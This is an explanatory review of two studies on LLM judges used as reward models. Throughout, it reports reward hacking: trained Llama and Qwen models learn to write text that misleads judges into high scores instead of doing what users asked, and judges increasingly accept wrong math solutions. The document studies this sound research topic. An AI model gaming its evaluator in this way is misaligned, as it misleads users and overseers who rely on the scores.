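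In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on requests without a checkable answer. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a gold-standard judge, had it score answers from 0 to 9, and used those scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

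The reasoning judges began by imitating the gold judge's own chains of thought. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

*r* = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81,

so that a score 3 points off earned 0.89 and a score 9 points off earned nothing. An invalid score cost a point. Each finished judge then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of training, with trainees from the Llama and Qwen families. Finally, the gold judge scored the trainees' answers to 1,000 new requests.

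The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect, 0 is chance), and what happened when they supplied the reward.

| Judge | Reasons first | Agreement | Trainees' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | no | 87.8 | fell by the end |
| Qwen3-14B with written criteria | no | 89.7 | fell by the end |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning only | yes | 86.0 | stayed low |
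| Qwen3-4B, imitation first | yes | 85.9 | kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation first | yes | 89.3 | kept rising |

Agreement on fixed answers poorly predicted what happened in training. By the end, all the judges gave their trainees nearly the highest possible scores, but only the reasoning judges that had imitated the gold judge produced trainees that the gold judge also rated highly. When the judges didn't reason, the gold judge's ratings of their trainees rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but none prevented it.

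Giving the judge written criteria did not close the gap either. The gold judge wrote a separate list of criteria for each request, and Qwen3-14B had that list both while it learned to judge and while it supplied the reward. This gave it the highest agreement in the table, but the models trained on its rewards still failed. The criteria may have told the judge what a good answer should contain without making the judge harder to mislead about whether an answer did.

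### What the successful trainees had learned

The trainees with high gold scores earned them without writing good answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B trainee and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned to write text that misled the judge about the task and the quality of the response. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about this behaviour, but the judge still gave the outputs high scores.

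A different judge did no better. Arena-Hard is a popular test in which, by default, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The same trainee won 89.6% of the comparisons in creative writing, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and almost as many as o3 (92.4%). A second trainee, trained with a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them, came close to o3 on the test's hard prompts (86.2% against 86.8%).

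Both judges had a similar weakness, as models from one company often do, so the second judge's high score is less reassuring than it would normally be from a judge that used a different method. The effect was also not universal. Trainees that started from Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard.

Given this result, Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that the reasoning judges reproduced the gold judge better, but not that they were better at recognising good answers. A trainee exploits whatever mistakes its own judge makes. If the gold judge doesn't make those mistakes, the gold judge's scores fall and reveal the failure. If the small judge has copied the gold judge closely enough to share its mistakes, the trainee misleads both and the scores keep rising.

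The reasoning judges had also learned more from the gold judge, because they were trained on its chains of thought and the others only on its scores. The judges that reasoned but were trained only by reinforcement learning are a fairer comparison, and they failed in much the same way as the judges without reasoning. Among the judges trained on the gold judge's chains of thought, those that wrote about 980 tokens per verdict led to higher gold scores than those that wrote about 200 or 40, though longer chains also gave them more of the gold judge's reasoning to copy.

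These findings weaken some of the evidence for other remedies. Wang and colleagues support their reward for reasons partly with a 7% gain in creative writing on Arena-Hard, where misleading text can also earn a high score. Lai and colleagues' method improved trainees in science and coding too, which is better evidence because those answers can usually be checked with an answer key or a test program.

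### Whether a stronger judge only delays the failure

An answer key also lets researchers detect reward hacking without trusting another judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Wang examined whether the speed and extent of reward hacking depend on the judge's ability or on how much more capable the judge is than the model being trained.

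The table shows five judges paired with the smaller trainee, which has 0.5 billion parameters and solved 33% of new problems at the start. Discrimination is the probability that the judge rates a random right solution above a random wrong one. The last column gives the number of training steps until the false acceptance rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100%.

| Judge | Discrimination | Solutions accepted, start and step 150 (%) | Solutions right at step 150 (%) | Steps to halfway |
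|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68, 100 | 9 | 19 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59, 94 | 21 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60, 88 | 30 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57, 91 | 25 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47, 58 | 33 | 192 (estimate) |

Every judge in the table accepted more solutions after training, and none of the trainees clearly improved. The wrong solutions the judges accepted were mostly ordinary, fluent working containing a mistake. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

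Small trainees may not improve much in such a short run, whatever the reward, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger trainee, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 percentage points, which suggests the judges had limited its progress. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so its lack of progress under the judges can't be attributed to them. The weakest Qwen judge does, however, explain its fall from 33% to 9%.

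To compare the two explanations, Wang measured the judge's lead over the trainee as

gap = ln(*D* / (1 − *D*)) − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *D* is the judge's discrimination and *p* is the trainee's accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 2.4 over the smaller trainee. The 7-billion-parameter judge had a gap of only 1.5 over the larger trainee, because that trainee was better at mathematics. If the gap set the pace, the first judge should have held out at least as long. It reached the halfway point after about 26 steps, and the second after about 90.

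Across all 12 pairings, judges with better discrimination accepted fewer additional wrong solutions (rank correlation −0.69, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap was weaker, but 12 pairings are too few to rule out the gap as a factor. Judge size was a reliable predictor only within a model family. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, false acceptance rose 37% of the way from its starting rate to 100% with Qwen, 67% with Llama and 85% with OLMo.

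In these runs, a more discriminating judge delayed and limited the failure. It is less clear whether the limit would last, because most runs ended after 150 to 250 steps, and with one Llama judge false acceptance was still rising late in training. In Liu and colleagues' much longer runs, the gold scores of the trainees with reasoning judges began to climb quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, probably when the trainees learned to mislead the judges, so a 250-step run would have missed the change.

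Wang's judges also answered only yes or no, without reasoning first and without training as judges, so the study can't show whether reasoning or judge training would have helped them resist. Only one judge was smaller than its trainee, and it could solve the problems about as well as the trainee could. The study therefore didn't test a judge clearly weaker than the model it trains, which is the case that matters most for overseeing advanced models. Wang cites work by Kenton and colleagues (2026) in which weakening the judge further made reward hacking happen faster.
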